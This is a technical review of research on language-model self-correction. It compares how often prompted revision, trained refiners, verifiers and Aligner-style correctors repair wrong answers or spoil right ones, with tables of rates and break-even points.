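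Prompt bias also fits an explanation that Huang and colleagues proposed. A good first prompt already draws out the best answer the model is likely to give. A request for review adds text but no new information about the problem, and the model then fits its answer to the combined text. On a multiple-choice question, where the wrong options often look relevant, a request to reconsider may be enough to make the model switch to another option.

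Measurements inside a model provide some evidence for this kind of influence. *Explaining Intrinsic Moral Self-Correction with Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) measured how prompts meant to elicit more ethical text shifted a model's hidden representations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Adding these shifts directly changed the model's behaviour more than the prompts had. Such a shift could change an answer even if the model had found nothing wrong with it. But the study concerned moral behaviour, so it doesn't show that the same thing happens in arithmetic.

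A successful repair published by Huang and colleagues also suggests that a revision may depend little on the critique before it. In the problem, a host invites 16 guests and needs 0.75 gift bags for each, because a quarter of them won't turn up. Each bag costs $2. GPT-3.5 allowed for the absent guests twice and put the total cost at $18. When told to find problems with its answer, it identified the correct figure of 0.75 bags per guest as the error, then recalculated and reached the right answer, $24. It corrected the answer by solving the problem again, which can also turn a right answer into a wrong one.

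Models may also be biased towards their own text, a problem that *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) calls a "self-correction blind spot". ChatGPT's approval of 94% of its arithmetic answers is consistent with such a bias but doesn't establish it, because ChatGPT might have approved the same solutions from another writer. The bias can't explain why models abandon right answers, since it would also protect those. It could explain why the next round doesn't catch the mistake, because the feedback comes from the model that wrote the revision, and if that model tends to approve its own work, it will approve a spoiled answer too.

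### Where a second look does help

Huang and colleagues limited their conclusion to reasoning. They noted that models can often tell whether a response is inappropriate, so revision may still improve safety or style, as in Constitutional AI. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024) similarly found no reliable evidence that prompted models could correct themselves in general, except on tasks unusually suited to it, such as those whose answers can be split into parts. It also found that self-correction worked with reliable outside feedback, such as results from running code, or after training on large amounts of data.

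*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) makes a stronger case for loops. It tested five models on tasks that included SAT, which requires assigning true or false to each variable so that a logical formula holds. A solution can be very hard to find but is easy to check. Revision raised accuracy from 34.6% to 65.0% for Mistral Large and from 97.0% to 100% for Gemini 3 Pro. No model changed more than 2.1% of all its answers from right to wrong.

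The same model, Claude Haiku 4.5, behaved very differently on other tasks. The table gives its rates, calculated from the study's counts. BBEH is a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, and Humanity's Last Exam is a set of expert-level questions.

| Benchmark | Right at first | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers spoiled | Right after revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT | 75.6% | 73% | 0% | 93.6% |
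| BBEH, open-ended | 28.8% | 14% | 24% | 31.9% |
| BBEH, multiple choice | 35.0% | 20% | 38% | 34.5% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, multiple choice | 11.0% | 12% | 77% | 13.5% |

On Humanity's Last Exam, revision changed more than three-quarters of Claude Haiku's right answers to wrong ones. Its score still rose by 2.5 points, a gain that was not statistically significant, because few of its original answers were right. Many of those right answers were probably lucky guesses, which revision replaced with new guesses.

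To test whether ease of checking explains where revision helps, Stav and colleagues had two language models rate how easy each BBEH task is to check. Tasks rated easier tended to gain more from revision, with a rank correlation of 0.65. The ratings may reflect the biases of the models that gave them, but the pattern fits the SAT results. In the word-association game Codenames, where no clue is simply right or wrong, Claude Haiku replaced its initial clue in about 99% of turns and its score fell, while the other four models improved.

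Another study shows that revision can spoil answers even when they are easy to check. Wan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Output Critique*, ran one round of Self-Refine on newer models. In Game of 24, one of their five tasks, the model must combine four numbers to make 24, so the result can be checked with simple arithmetic. The middle columns show repaired and spoiled answers as shares of all the puzzles.

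| Model | Game of 24, first answer | Repaired | Spoiled | After one round | Average of five tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 38.8% | 11.2% | 24.5% | 25.5% | 30 → 25 |
| GPT-4o | 17.4% | 27.6% | 11.2% | 33.7% | 34 → 36 |
| o3-mini | 86.7% | 11.2% | 11.2% | 86.7% | 73 → 70 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.7% | 5.1% | 37.8% | 52.0% | 69 → 61 |

DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, spoiled nearly 45% of its right answers. A model benefits from an easy check only if it carries out the check. Stav and colleagues also used different models and prompts, so the two studies don't directly contradict each other.

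Wan and colleagues did better with a loop that doesn't critique the draft. The model first restates the problem in general terms, listing its variables and constraints, then uses this description to write a new answer. GPT-4o mini's score on Game of 24 rose from 38.8% to 87.8%, and spoiled answers fell to 2.0% of puzzles. As with the concepts task in *Self-Refine*, a fairer comparison would give the model that description before its first answer.

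### Fixing faults without finding them

Most of these tests use questions with a single right answer, but users often ask for essays or legal analysis. In *RefineBench*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) wrote a checklist of about ten requirements for each of 1,000 problems in 11 fields. An answer passed only if GPT-4.1 judged that it met every requirement. They tested 34 models, which could revise each answer up to four times or stop earlier.

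Without feedback, pass rates changed by anywhere from −2.5 to +2.6 points. The researchers also tried giving models the full checklist, or telling them exactly which requirements they had missed. The table gives pass rates after the final revision.

| Information given before revision | Gemini 2.5 Pro (29.5% at first) | Llama 3.1 70B (4.7% at first) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.3% | 4.6% |
| The full checklist | 75.8% | 48.2% |
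| The requirements missed | 94.7% | 69.7% |

Both models could fix many faults when told what to fix. Lee and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is identifying what needs correction. But the checklist also shows a model what the judge checks for, which the original question may not have made clear. The rise from 31.3% to 75.8% therefore reflects both better fault-finding and more information about the task. When the researchers revealed only half of the missed requirements, models fixed those and made little progress on the rest.

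Unaided revision helped in some fields. In law, Claude Opus 4.1 gained 7.8 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 5.0, but both gained little in mathematics and statistics. GPT-5 showed the opposite pattern. The reason for these differences isn't clear.

The pass rate can hide damage, because an answer that already fails one requirement can fail others without lowering the rate. DeepSeek-R1's pass rate barely changed in its second revision, from 8.5% to 8.6%. But the study's breakdown, which appears to count individual requirements, shows that the model lost 43% of those it had met and fixed only 14% of those it had missed.

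### Repairs that only change the format

Some measured repairs and damage only reflect whether the scoring software could extract an answer. In the study by Wan and colleagues, a loop that checks answers against a list of questions lowered o3-mini's score on Game of 24 from 86.7% to zero. A strong model is unlikely to fail every puzzle after solving most of them, so the revised answers were more likely in a format the software couldn't parse.

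Chen and colleagues separated these effects by splitting the change in accuracy into three parts:

change = change among answers readable both times + right answers that became readable − right answers that became unreadable

An apparent gain from revision can come from a change in format as well as from a changed answer. In 12 combinations of model and benchmark where at least 5% of first answers were unreadable, format generally had a larger effect than changed answers. The largest apparent gain was 14.5 points, for the nine-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Changed answers accounted for only 0.8 of those points.

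Format problems can also make revision look harmful. The researchers' original prompts contained a placeholder for the answer, which models sometimes copied instead of replacing. The request for revision also led models to write long solutions that ran out of space before reaching an answer. The researchers fixed the prompts, allowed more space, and repeated the tests. The table shows some of the resulting changes in accuracy, in percentage points.

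| Qwen3.5 model and benchmark | Original prompts: total / due to format | Repaired prompts: total / due to format |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion parameters, GSM8K | −9.0 / −10.3 | +1.0 / 0.0 |
| 2 billion, GSM8K | −21.3 / −12.3 | −1.7 / +0.7 |
| 2 billion, MMLU | −5.3 / −5.7 | +8.0 / +10.3 |
| 4 billion, GSM8K | −6.8 / −6.5 | +1.0 / +1.3 |

New prompts could also have changed the models' reasoning, so Chen and colleagues ran a more direct test. They kept the text of each draft and revision, added a request for the final answer, and restricted the model's reply to valid letters or numbers. This made every answer readable without further reasoning. In the eight cases with the most unreadable answers, the restriction typically removed 71% of the gap between the total change and the part due to changed answers. The 14.5-point gain on MMLU shrank to 5.3 points. Some of the remaining gain may be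 real, or the new request may itself have helped the model.

On TriviaQA, a set of short factual questions, revision improved the content of answers by roughly one to five points. The two smallest models often changed readable answers, and in five of six tests those changes lowered accuracy. Most of the evidence comes from models with at most 12 billion parameters and no extended reasoning. In a check on two much larger models, all of the gains appeared to come from format, but the data were incomplete and many first answers were unreadable.

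These results don't overturn the finding that revision spoils right answers. Huang and colleagues had added formatting instructions to their prompts, and in their yogurt example the model changed a right number to a wrong one. But the bounds derived from their totals count any answer marked wrong as spoiled. Some of GPT-4's 8 to 17 lost answers could have been right but unreadable, and we can't tell how many from the totals alone.

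## Trained refiners, 2022 to 2024: knowing how to fix without knowing when

Between 2022 and 2024, several groups trained correctors specifically to repair wrong solutions instead of relying on prompts. Welleck, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Sequences by Learning to [Self-]Correct*, trained one model to revise another's output. In their mathematical experiments, each answer was a short Python program, and the corrector was GPT-Neo, a language model with 1.3 billion parameters. Training worked as follows:

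1. The generator writes many programs for each problem.
2. Each program gets a value of 1 if it runs and prints the right answer, and 0 otherwise.
3. The method pairs two programs for the same problem whenever the second has a higher value than the first. The first serves as the draft and the second as the target.
4. The corrector trains on these pairs, more often on pairs of similar programs.
5. The corrector writes new programs, which join the pool, and the pairing starts again.

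The target in each pair must score higher than the draft, and only two scores are possible, so every draft is wrong and every target is right. This rule also excludes pairs in which the draft and target are identical. The share of flawed drafts is therefore 100%, and the training data contains no case in which the corrector should leave the draft unchanged. Preferring pairs of similar programs encourages small edits, but it doesn't teach the corrector to make no edits when the draft is already correct.

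The system therefore needs a separate stopping rule. It can make a fixed number of corrections, or stop when the value is high enough. The second rule works for writing a sentence that must contain certain words, because software can check for them. It doesn't work in mathematics, where the value depends on the right answer, which is not known in advance.

### How much the missing stopping rule cost

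Welleck and colleagues tested the corrector on every draft, and then only on the wrong drafts, which they identified using the correct answers. The difference between the two scores is pd, the share of all drafts that were right before the corrector spoiled them. Dividing pd by p, the share of drafts that were right, gives the damage rate, d. All figures are percentages.

| Problems | First drafts right | After correcting every draft | After correcting wrong drafts only | Correction rate | Damage rate | Break-even point |
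|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiArith | 60.0 | 98.3 | 99.2 | 98 | 1 | 99 |
| Four arithmetic sets combined | 49.0 | 73.5 | 78.2 | 57 | 10 | 86 |
| GSM8K | 8.6 | 21.3 | 24.2 | 17 | 35 | 33 |

On GSM8K, the corrector made more than a third of the correct programs incorrect. Accuracy still more than doubled because so few programs had been correct to begin with.

The same corrector also improved programs written by a much larger generator, an instruction-trained version of GPT-3. Accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.9% on the combined sets and from 36.8% to 45.0% on GSM8K, but the corrector received only wrong drafts. If it had received every draft and spoiled correct ones at the rates in the table, accuracy would have fallen to about 83% on the combined sets and 32% on GSM8K. These are rough estimates, because the corrector might have spoiled GPT-3's correct programs at a different rate.

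Another experiment suggests that the corrector could leave good programs alone if told they were good. A language model given a reference solution wrote feedback on each program, and wrote "Correct" when the program was right. After up to five rounds without feedback, correcting every draft scored 5.5 points lower than correcting only the wrong ones. With feedback, the gap was 0.6 points. This method can't be used on new problems because the feedback model needs the reference solution.

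### GLoRe: the same refiners on all drafts and on wrong drafts

In *GLoRe*, Havrilla, Raparthy and colleagues (2024) divided correction into deciding when to revise, where to start and how to proceed. They used Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters on GSM8K and SVAMP, a set of shorter arithmetic problems. They first trained each generator on its own correct solutions until its accuracy stopped rising.

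They then trained refiners for two kinds of revision. In global refinement, the model reads the question and the draft and writes a whole new solution. Its training data pairs a wrong solution by the student with a correct one to the same question. In local refinement, the model keeps the steps before the first error and continues from there. Its training data pairs a wrong solution with a successful continuation from the last valid step.

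A "BAD" marker shows the refiner where to begin. It comes before the first wrong step for local refinement and at the start of the draft for global refinement. Every training draft is wrong and carries the marker, so the refiner can't learn from the marker how a good draft differs from a bad one.

When the global refiners revised every test draft, accuracy fell for the 7B model on GSM8K and rose by at most one point in the other three cases. Local refinement did somewhat better, perhaps because a verifier placed the marker, which also indicated whether there was an error. When the refiners received only wrong drafts, they raised overall accuracy by an average of about 10 points on GSM8K and 8 on SVAMP.

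These results set a lower limit on how many correct drafts the refiners spoiled. The 7B global refiner fixed 20.3% of wrong GSM8K drafts, which would have raised accuracy by 10.5 points on its own. Since accuracy fell, the refiner must have turned more than 10.5% of all drafts from right to wrong. The table applies the same reasoning to all four global refiners.

| Model and problems | Drafts right at first | Wrong drafts fixed | Lowest possible damage rate |
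|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, GSM8K | 48.5% | 20.3% | about 22% |
| 13B, GSM8K | 53% | 28.1% | about 23% |
| 7B, SVAMP | 58% | 14.0% | about 8% |
| 13B, SVAMP | 69% | 25.5% | about 10% |

All four refiners were working near or above their break-even points, so a better student could easily have made them harmful.

Penalising damage directly did not solve the problem. In a separate GSM8K experiment, Havrilla and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a refiner, giving it a point for fixing a wrong draft and deducting one for spoiling a right one. The refiner learned to return the draft's answer and scored 36%, the same as leaving every draft unchanged. A refiner trained on pairs of wrong and right solutions scored 39%, while a Llama 2 model that was only prompted to refine scored 15%. Removing the penalty didn't stop the copying, so the penalty can't be the only cause. The researchers think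 a bias towards copying kept the refiner from trying enough revisions to find successful ones.

### Why an outcome verifier flags valid steps

A separate verifier can determine when to revise. The obvious choice is an outcome verifier, which takes a question and a solution and estimates the probability that the final answer is right. To train one, Havrilla and colleagues sampled many solutions from the student and labelled every step by whether the final answer was right, so a wrong answer made all the steps count as wrong, including valid ones before the first error.

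For an unfinished solution, the outcome verifier learns how often the student succeeds from that point. If the student nearly always fails at division, the verifier will give a division problem a low score before the student has written any steps. That score may predict failure accurately, but it doesn't show that the draft contains an error. A refiner that relies on it will revise valid work on any problem the student usually gets wrong.

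For their stepwise verifier, the student writes eight new continuations from each step, and the step is labeled valid if any of them reaches the right answer. If the student has a 20% chance of succeeding from a valid step, the outcome method labels that step valid 20% of the time. The stepwise method does so 83% of the time, because the chance of at least one success in eight attempts is 1 − 0.8⁸. If the student's chance is only 5%, the stepwise figure falls to 34%, so the method still mislabels many valid steps on the hardest problems.

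A lucky guess could also make a faulty step look valid. To reduce this risk, the researchers counted a successful continuation only if it used the intermediate results that came before it. When they labelled 257 steps by hand, their labels agreed with the automatic ones 94% of the time.

On GSM8K, the stepwise method raised the accuracy of judgements about individual steps from 73% to 81% at 13B, and from 74% to 79% at 7B. The improvement was smaller on SVAMP, where the students were more accurate and their failures were a better sign of a real error. However, the stepwise verifier was worse than the outcome verifier at judging final answers, with 80% accuracy against 85% on GSM8K at 13B. Knowing that a student is bad at division helps to predict whether its final answer is right, but does little to locate an error.

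Verifiers also depend on the generator they learned from. Havrilla and colleagues trained one outcome verifier on each of two students, and each verifier did worse than the other on solutions from the student it wasn't trained on. A team that replaces its generator may therefore need to retrain its verifier as well as measure its corrector again.

### Accepting a revision by ranking

In the final system, the stepwise verifier finds the first error in the draft, and the refiners write one global and one local revision. The outcome verifier then scores the draft and both revisions, and the system keeps the highest-scoring one. This acceptance rule lets the system return the original draft if neither revision scores higher.

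Local and global refinement fix different problems, so having both helps. Each fixed about 28% of the 13B student's wrong GSM8K drafts, and together they fixed 41%. Local refinement can repair a mistake near the end without changing the rest, while global refinement can replace a valid approach that needs an operation the student is bad at.

Ranking the three solutions raised the 13B student's accuracy on GSM8K from 53% to 65%. Perfect choices would have raised it to about 72%, so the verifier achieved roughly three-fifths of the possible gain. Because the refinement system produces three solutions, the researchers compared it with having the student answer each question three times and using the same verifier to choose the best answer. On GSM8K, the refinement system scored about eight points higher, so the extra attempts don't explain all of its gain. On SVAMP, choosing the best of three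 attempts did nearly as well as refinement.

Ranking may work well here partly because it compares solutions to the same question. If the verifier scores all solutions to division problems too low, the draft and its revisions may still be ranked in the same order. A gate that revises every draft scoring below 50% could revise correct drafts because of the same error. But ranking isn't reliably better. In the translation experiments, choosing between whole sentences by quality estimation lowered scores.

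Ranking also worked on open-ended requests in a newer system. In *Verifier-Harness Co-Evolution for Training-Free Self-Improvement on Open-Ended Tasks* (2026), a verifier accepted 94 of 360 proposed revisions. Outside judges preferred the revision in 73 of those cases, preferred the draft in 7 and called 14 a tie.

### One refiner with five verifiers

In *Small Language Models Need Strong Verifiers to Self-Correct Reasoning* (2024), Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues isolated the effect of the verifier by keeping the refiner the same. They trained Llama 2 13B to criticise and rewrite wrong solutions. To get training data, they showed the model a wrong solution beside a right one and asked it to explain the errors. They kept only critiques that led the model to the right answer, about a quarter of the total for GSM8K.

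A gate then selected which drafts to revise. The table shows results on GSM8K drafts, 42.7% of which were correct. F1 measures how well each verifier classified the drafts.

| Verifier | F1 | Accuracy after correction | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B, trained to verify | 47.3 | 42.8% | +0.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 59.7 | 31.5% | −11.2 |
| GPT-3.5, combining ten judgements | 63.6 | 38.1% | −4.6 |
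| GPT-4 | 89.2 | 46.3% | +3.6 |
| The right answers | 100 | 51.4% | +8.7 |

GPT-3.5 did far more harm than the small verifier despite having a higher F1. When GPT-3.5 decided what to revise, the net loss was 11.2 points. The refiner could add at most 8.7 points, so it spoiled between 26% and 47% of the right answers. GPT-3.5 must therefore have wrongly flagged at least 26% of them.

The small verifier avoided this harm because the researchers had set its threshold to give the highest accuracy on separate data. A poor verifier with a well-chosen threshold seldom calls the refiner, so it does little harm but also little good. Training the refiner on more data didn't help when the small verifier decided which answers to refine, but it did help when GPT-4 or the correct answers were used instead.

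The small verifier was more useful for choosing among several attempts than for gating correction. With untuned Llama 2 13B as the generator, gated correction raised accuracy only from 37.2% to 37.5%. Sampling ten solutions and weighting their votes by the verifier's scores gave 44.3%, and also refining the low-scoring solutions gave 46.0%. But sampling ten solutions took 4.5 times as long as writing one answer, while gated correction took 1.3 times as long.

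### False alarms when most drafts are good

A false alarm costs accuracy only if the corrector then spoils the draft. Polat, Kurban and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning*, derived a formula that splits the correction and damage rates as Chen and colleagues do:

change = (1 − p)rs − pfb

The verifier flags a share r of the bad drafts and a share f (its false-alarm rate) of the good ones. The corrector then fixes a share s of the flagged bad drafts and spoils a share b of the flagged good ones.

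Suppose a verifier flags 80% of bad drafts and 10% of good ones. The corrector fixes half of the flagged bad drafts and spoils 30% of the flagged good ones. The table shows the results for 1,000 drafts.

| | p = 0.50 | p = 0.90 | p = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad drafts flagged | 400 | 80 | 40 |
| Good drafts flagged | 50 | 90 | 95 |
| Flagged drafts that are bad | 89% | 47% | 30% |
| Bad drafts fixed | 200 | 40 | 20 |
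| Good drafts spoiled | 15 | 27 | 28.5 |
| Net change | +185 | +13 | −8.5 |
| False-alarm rate at which the gain disappears | none | 15% | 7% |

At p = 0.95, more than two-thirds of the flagged drafts are good, and the verifier would need a false-alarm rate below 7% to increase the number of right answers. At p = 0.99, the limit would be about 1.3%. Even a perfect verifier would add only 25 right answers per 1,000 drafts at p = 0.95, because the corrector fixes half of the 50 bad ones.

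The same pattern appears in real systems. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) studied ten language models that complete tasks by typing commands into a computer. It reconstructed each model's first complete solution and compared its true quality with the result of the model's own checks. The models flagged roughly 10% of correct solutions as wrong. For Qwen3.5-9B, whose first solutions were correct 12% of the time, 98.7% of flagged solutions were actually wrong. For Claude Opus 4.8, whose first solutions were correct 49% of the time, the figure was 85.5%. If Opus kept the same detection and false-alarm rates but 95% of its first solutions were correct, only about 23% of those it flagged would actually be wrong.

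Checking still raised these models' average accuracy from 32% for first solutions to 57% for final ones, because most first solutions were wrong and the models could run tests on them.

*MatSciBench* (2025) had five models without extended reasoning review their own answers to materials science questions. The reviews improved 233 answers and worsened 342. In 69.6% of the cases where a right answer became wrong, the model had criticised something that was not a mistake. Accuracy fell by 2.6% on easy questions and 1.1% on hard ones, as the formula predicts when easy questions start with more right answers.

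A more sensitive verifier can also fail to improve accuracy. Polat and colleagues first used a database check that caught 19% of wrong values for formation energy, a property of chemical compounds. They then added a second check that flagged any value on which the model's repeated answers disagreed. Together, the checks caught about 95% of the errors in answers from which the software could read a value, but accuracy stayed the same or fell. For one model, Claude Sonnet 5, the second check also flagged 94% of correct values. The check didn't supply a correct value, so the model had to guess again.

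A verifier that raises no false alarms may also miss most errors. *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Spontaneous Self-Correction* (2025) reports how two models judged their own solutions to 500 competition mathematics problems. The 70-billion-parameter model flagged none of its 385 correct solutions, but only 15 of its 115 wrong ones. Revising the flagged solutions could therefore do no damage, but it could raise accuracy by at most three percentage points. The 8-billion-parameter model flagged 29 of its 295 correct solutions and 135 of its 205 wrong ones, so revision could raise its accuracy by up to 27 points or lower it by up to 5.8.

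### Later systems that train or restrain the verifier

Newer methods train models on when to revise. In *ReVISE* (2025), a model checks its draft and produces a "refine" marker only if the check indicates that the draft needs work. Unlike the marker in *GLoRe*, this one can distinguish good drafts from bad ones. *PAG* (2025) trains one model to alternate between solving a problem and checking the solution, revising only when the solution fails the check.

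In *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, Wu and Raghunathan (2026) focused on the verifier. A model that sees a reference solution can often find an error it would otherwise miss. They had Qwen3-8B write verdicts and feedback while it could see the reference, then trained a copy to produce similar responses without it. On difficult mathematics problems, up to 20 rounds of revision with the trained verifier roughly doubled the accuracy reached with an untrained one. On the hardest science questions, accuracy rose from 1.5% without a verifier to 21.0% with the trained one. Training only on whether each solution was right or wrong helped little.

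Those tests used problems that Qwen3-8B originally solved less than 20% of the time, including many it never solved. With so few correct drafts, false alarms could hardly reduce accuracy. The trained verifier accepted correct solutions more reliably, but the results don't show whether it would improve a generator that was usually right.

A strict verifier is easier to justify when a wrong answer has serious consequences and the system can keep trying. *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (2025) describes a system that accepts an olympiad proof only after it passes five checks. If each check wrongly rejected 10% of correct proofs, independently of the others, 41% of correct proofs would fail at least one. But the model can dispute a reported error and clarify the proof instead of changing the argument, so a false alarm doesn't necessarily damage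 a correct proof.

On ordinary reasoning questions, making the verifier more or less strict may only trade one kind of failure for another. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) tested a form of local refinement that requires no special training. The model writes its solution in steps, judges the result, finds the first wrong step and continues from the step before it. They tried four rules for deciding when to revise, and the last column gives the break-even point implied by the averages across eight models.

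| Rule for revising | Wrong answers flagged | Right answers flagged | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers spoiled | Break-even point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single judgement is negative | 68% | 33% | 6.2% | 10.9% | 36% |
| Any of nine is negative | 95% | 69% | 8.1% | 21.4% | 27% |
| Most of nine are negative | 70% | 30% | 6.3% | 12.7% | 33% |
| All nine are negative | 35% | 5% | 3.5% | 6.0% | 37% |

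Requiring all nine judgements to be negative prevented many false alarms, but it also reduced repairs, so the break-even point hardly moved.

Samanta and colleagues got better results with an acceptance rule, which kept a revision only if the model approved it and otherwise returned the first answer. With this rule, the loop fixed more answers than it spoiled in nearly every round. They had noticed that most of the damage occurred when the loop ended without the model approving its answer. When the model judged a solution wrong but couldn't find the error, 51% of initially right answers ended up wrong. When it ran out of rounds, 77% did, compared with only 2.5% when the model approved the answer.

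## Correctors taught to copy, and correctors trained on their own mistakes

The refiners of 2022 to 2024 relied on a verifier, a gate or an acceptance rule to protect good drafts. Researchers have also tried to train the corrector itself to leave good drafts alone. One approach trains it on identity pairs, in which the target is the same as the input. Correct sentences serve the same purpose in training a grammar corrector. Another approach has a model revise its own drafts during training and rewards it according to whether each revision is right.

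### Aligner: copying first, correcting second

Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Aligner*, trained a small model to make other models' answers more helpful and less harmful. An Aligner reads a question and a draft answer and writes a new answer. It needs no access to the internals of the generator, the model that wrote the draft, so one Aligner can correct answers from many generators, including commercial ones. The researchers built versions with 2, 7 and 13 billion parameters and tested each on 11 generators.

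The training set contained about 50,000 examples, each with a question x, an original answer y_o and a corrected answer y_c. Training minimises

−E[log μ(y_c | y_o, x)]

Here μ is the probability that the Aligner assigns to the corrected answer, and E is the average over the training set. The formula makes the corrected answer as likely as possible. It contains no term that rewards copying, so any restraint has to come from the examples.

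Human annotators, GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B Chat wrote most of the corrections. The researchers prompted both models to change as little as possible and to leave already harmless answers alone. Answers that met the researchers' principles kept their original wording, so the data included some identity pairs from the start.

Ji and colleagues added more copying examples in a warm-up stage. They first trained the model on part of the data with each original answer as its own target, producing an "identity Aligner" that copies its input, and then trained it on the corrections. The grammar correctors were trained in the opposite order, on flawed sentences first and correct ones later. Later training can weaken what a model learned earlier, so a warm-up on copying may do less to keep the finished corrector from changing good drafts than a final stage on good drafts would.

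The researchers tried warm-ups on 2%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the training data and found that the warm-up improved the final results. They give the best range as "10k to 50k", which looks like a number of examples, but they were comparing proportions, so they may have meant 10% to 50%. They also say the right proportion is hard to determine.

To score an Aligner, GPT-4 and human annotators compared each revision with its draft. The score is

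(wins − losses) / (wins + losses + ties)

A win means the judge preferred the revision. A corrector that returned every draft unchanged would only tie, so it would score zero. A warm-up could raise the score by preventing needless edits or by improving necessary ones, and the experiment doesn't separate these two effects.

### Where the model decides to copy

Ji and colleagues also studied how the 7B Aligner internally represents the choice between copying and correcting. They compared the model's internal activity when the text so far followed the original answer with its activity when the text followed the correction. They extracted a single direction from the differences, a pattern of activity associated with correcting.

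Adding or subtracting this pattern while the model wrote changed how much it edited, from copying the draft at one extreme to rewriting far more than usual at the other. The amount of editing varied almost linearly with the pattern's strength (R² of about 0.93).

The researchers then measured the pattern in every layer while the model wrote the first 20 tokens of two answers. The model mostly corrected one draft and tended to copy the other. The two cases differed mainly in the early layers, which suggests that the model first determines how much to change and then makes the changes. The steering experiment is good evidence that the pattern controls the amount of editing. The evidence about early layers is weaker because it comes from two published examples. Neither experiment tests whether the drafts the model copies are the ones that were already good.

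### Aligners on models that were already aligned

The table shows net scores for helpfulness and harmlessness on HarmfulQA, a set of questions that ask for harmful content. Alpaca-7B had no safety training, while the two Llama 2 Chat models had a great deal.

| Drafts from | 2B Aligner | 7B Aligner | 13B Aligner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | +22.6 / +65.3 | +38.2 / +70.7 | +3.4 / +75.9 |
| GPT-4 | +12.5 / +29.2 | +16.3 / +28.0 | +25.1 / +20.1 |
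| Llama 2 7B Chat | +11.3 / +25.9 | −5.7 / +22.1 | +12.6 / +32.3 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | +21.3 / +7.2 | −6.6 / +4.1 | +6.3 / +7.6 |

Harmlessness improved most for Alpaca and least for Llama 2 70B Chat, as one would expect if the larger model's answers left less to fix. The 7B Aligner also made both Llama 2 models' answers less helpful on this test, but the other two Aligners made them more helpful, so correction doesn't always make good drafts less helpful.

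Aligner's training didn't match its use on Llama 2 70B Chat. By Ji and colleagues' measurements, the model's drafts were safer on average than the corrected answers in the training set. An Aligner that closely imitated those corrections could therefore have made the drafts less safe. The harmlessness scores stayed slightly positive, so this didn't happen on balance.

The scores don't directly measure damage to good answers, because nobody sorted the drafts into good and bad before correction and each published score is wins minus losses. On 700 questions, a score of −6.6 means about 46 more losses than wins, which could be 46 losses and no wins, or 373 losses and 327 wins. With the same generator, the same Aligner scored +5.2 for helpfulness on BeaverTails, another set of 700 prompts, and that result could include anywhere from 0 to 332 losses.

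A very high score does limit how often judges can have preferred the draft. On a test of empathy, the 13B Aligner scored +94.6 with Llama 2 70B Chat, which puts that share at 2.7% at most. But judges may like a revision even when the draft needed none. In one published example, a user mentioned having built a shelf from odd parts. Llama 2 70B Chat congratulated the user and offered to help with any worries about stability. The Aligner copied the congratulations but replaced the offer with an unfounded assurance that the shelf would be sturdy, and ended with a long, rambling sentence of encouragement.

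The best evidence that the Aligners avoid needless changes comes from tasks they weren't trained for. When a 7B Aligner based on Llama 2 corrected GPT-4's answers on MATH, a set of competition problems, GPT-4's result rose by 0.11%. A model that size would have spoiled many of the solutions if it had freely rewritten them. Ji and colleagues attribute such results partly to the Aligner's tendency to copy unfamiliar material.

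### Stream Aligner: one sentence at a time

An Aligner has to process a whole answer at once. *Stream Aligner* (Lou, Ji and colleagues, 2025) works sentence by sentence. The generator writes a sentence, the corrector copies or rewrites it, and the generator continues from the result. In one training example, the generator converts the base-12 number 1531 to 2,989. The correction works out each term and gets 2,485, so the rest of the answer can build on the right number.

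The training objective is the same as before, except that the model sees the question, the answer so far and the latest sentence. The language models that prepared the data followed the rule "Rewrite the bad, improve the neutral, and keep the good". Good sentences therefore become identity pairs, but the corrector also learns to edit merely acceptable ones.

Correcting one sentence at a time lets a good sentence survive next to a bad one, as word-level selection did in translation. But it also gives the corrector many more chances to do damage. Suppose the corrector spoils 2% of good sentences, independently, and one spoiled sentence ruins an answer. A correct 20-sentence solution would then fail about 33% of the time (1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.33), although the generator might repair some of the damage as it continues.

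The reported results are again net scores. With a 2B corrector and Llama 2 70B Chat, the headline gains were 41.2 points in helpfulness and 36.0 in harmlessness, both after seven rounds of correction. In the seven earlier measurements, the harmlessness score was negative six times and fell as low as −32.7, so the judge must have considered roughly a third or more of those corrected answers more harmful than the originals. Lou and colleagues blame unstable evaluation for the large swings, and the early answers were also only a few sentences long. In mathematics, an 8B corrector raised the accuracy of Llama 3 70B by 3.5 points, but this is also a net figure that doesn't separate repairs from damage.

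### Why imitating good corrections is not enough

Both Aligners learn from corrections that someone else wrote. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) asked whether a model could learn from its own corrections. They had Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash solve problems from MATH, then told it after each solution that there "might be an error" and asked it to correct the error if there was one. Accuracy fell from 52.6% to 41.4% after the second attempt.

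They first tried two kinds of supervised training. In the first, based on STaR, the model answered and revised many problems. The researchers kept only the cases in which a wrong answer became right, trained the model on them, and repeated the process three times. The second, Pair-SFT, matched wrong solutions with right ones to the same problem, much as Welleck and colleagues had done, but used one model as both generator and corrector. Every draft in both training sets was wrong, so the researchers then made a second version of each set that also included pairs in which both answers were correct.

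The table gives the results on 500 test problems, along with those of SCoRe, the method that Kumar and colleagues eventually developed. The correction and damage rates are calculated from the published totals.

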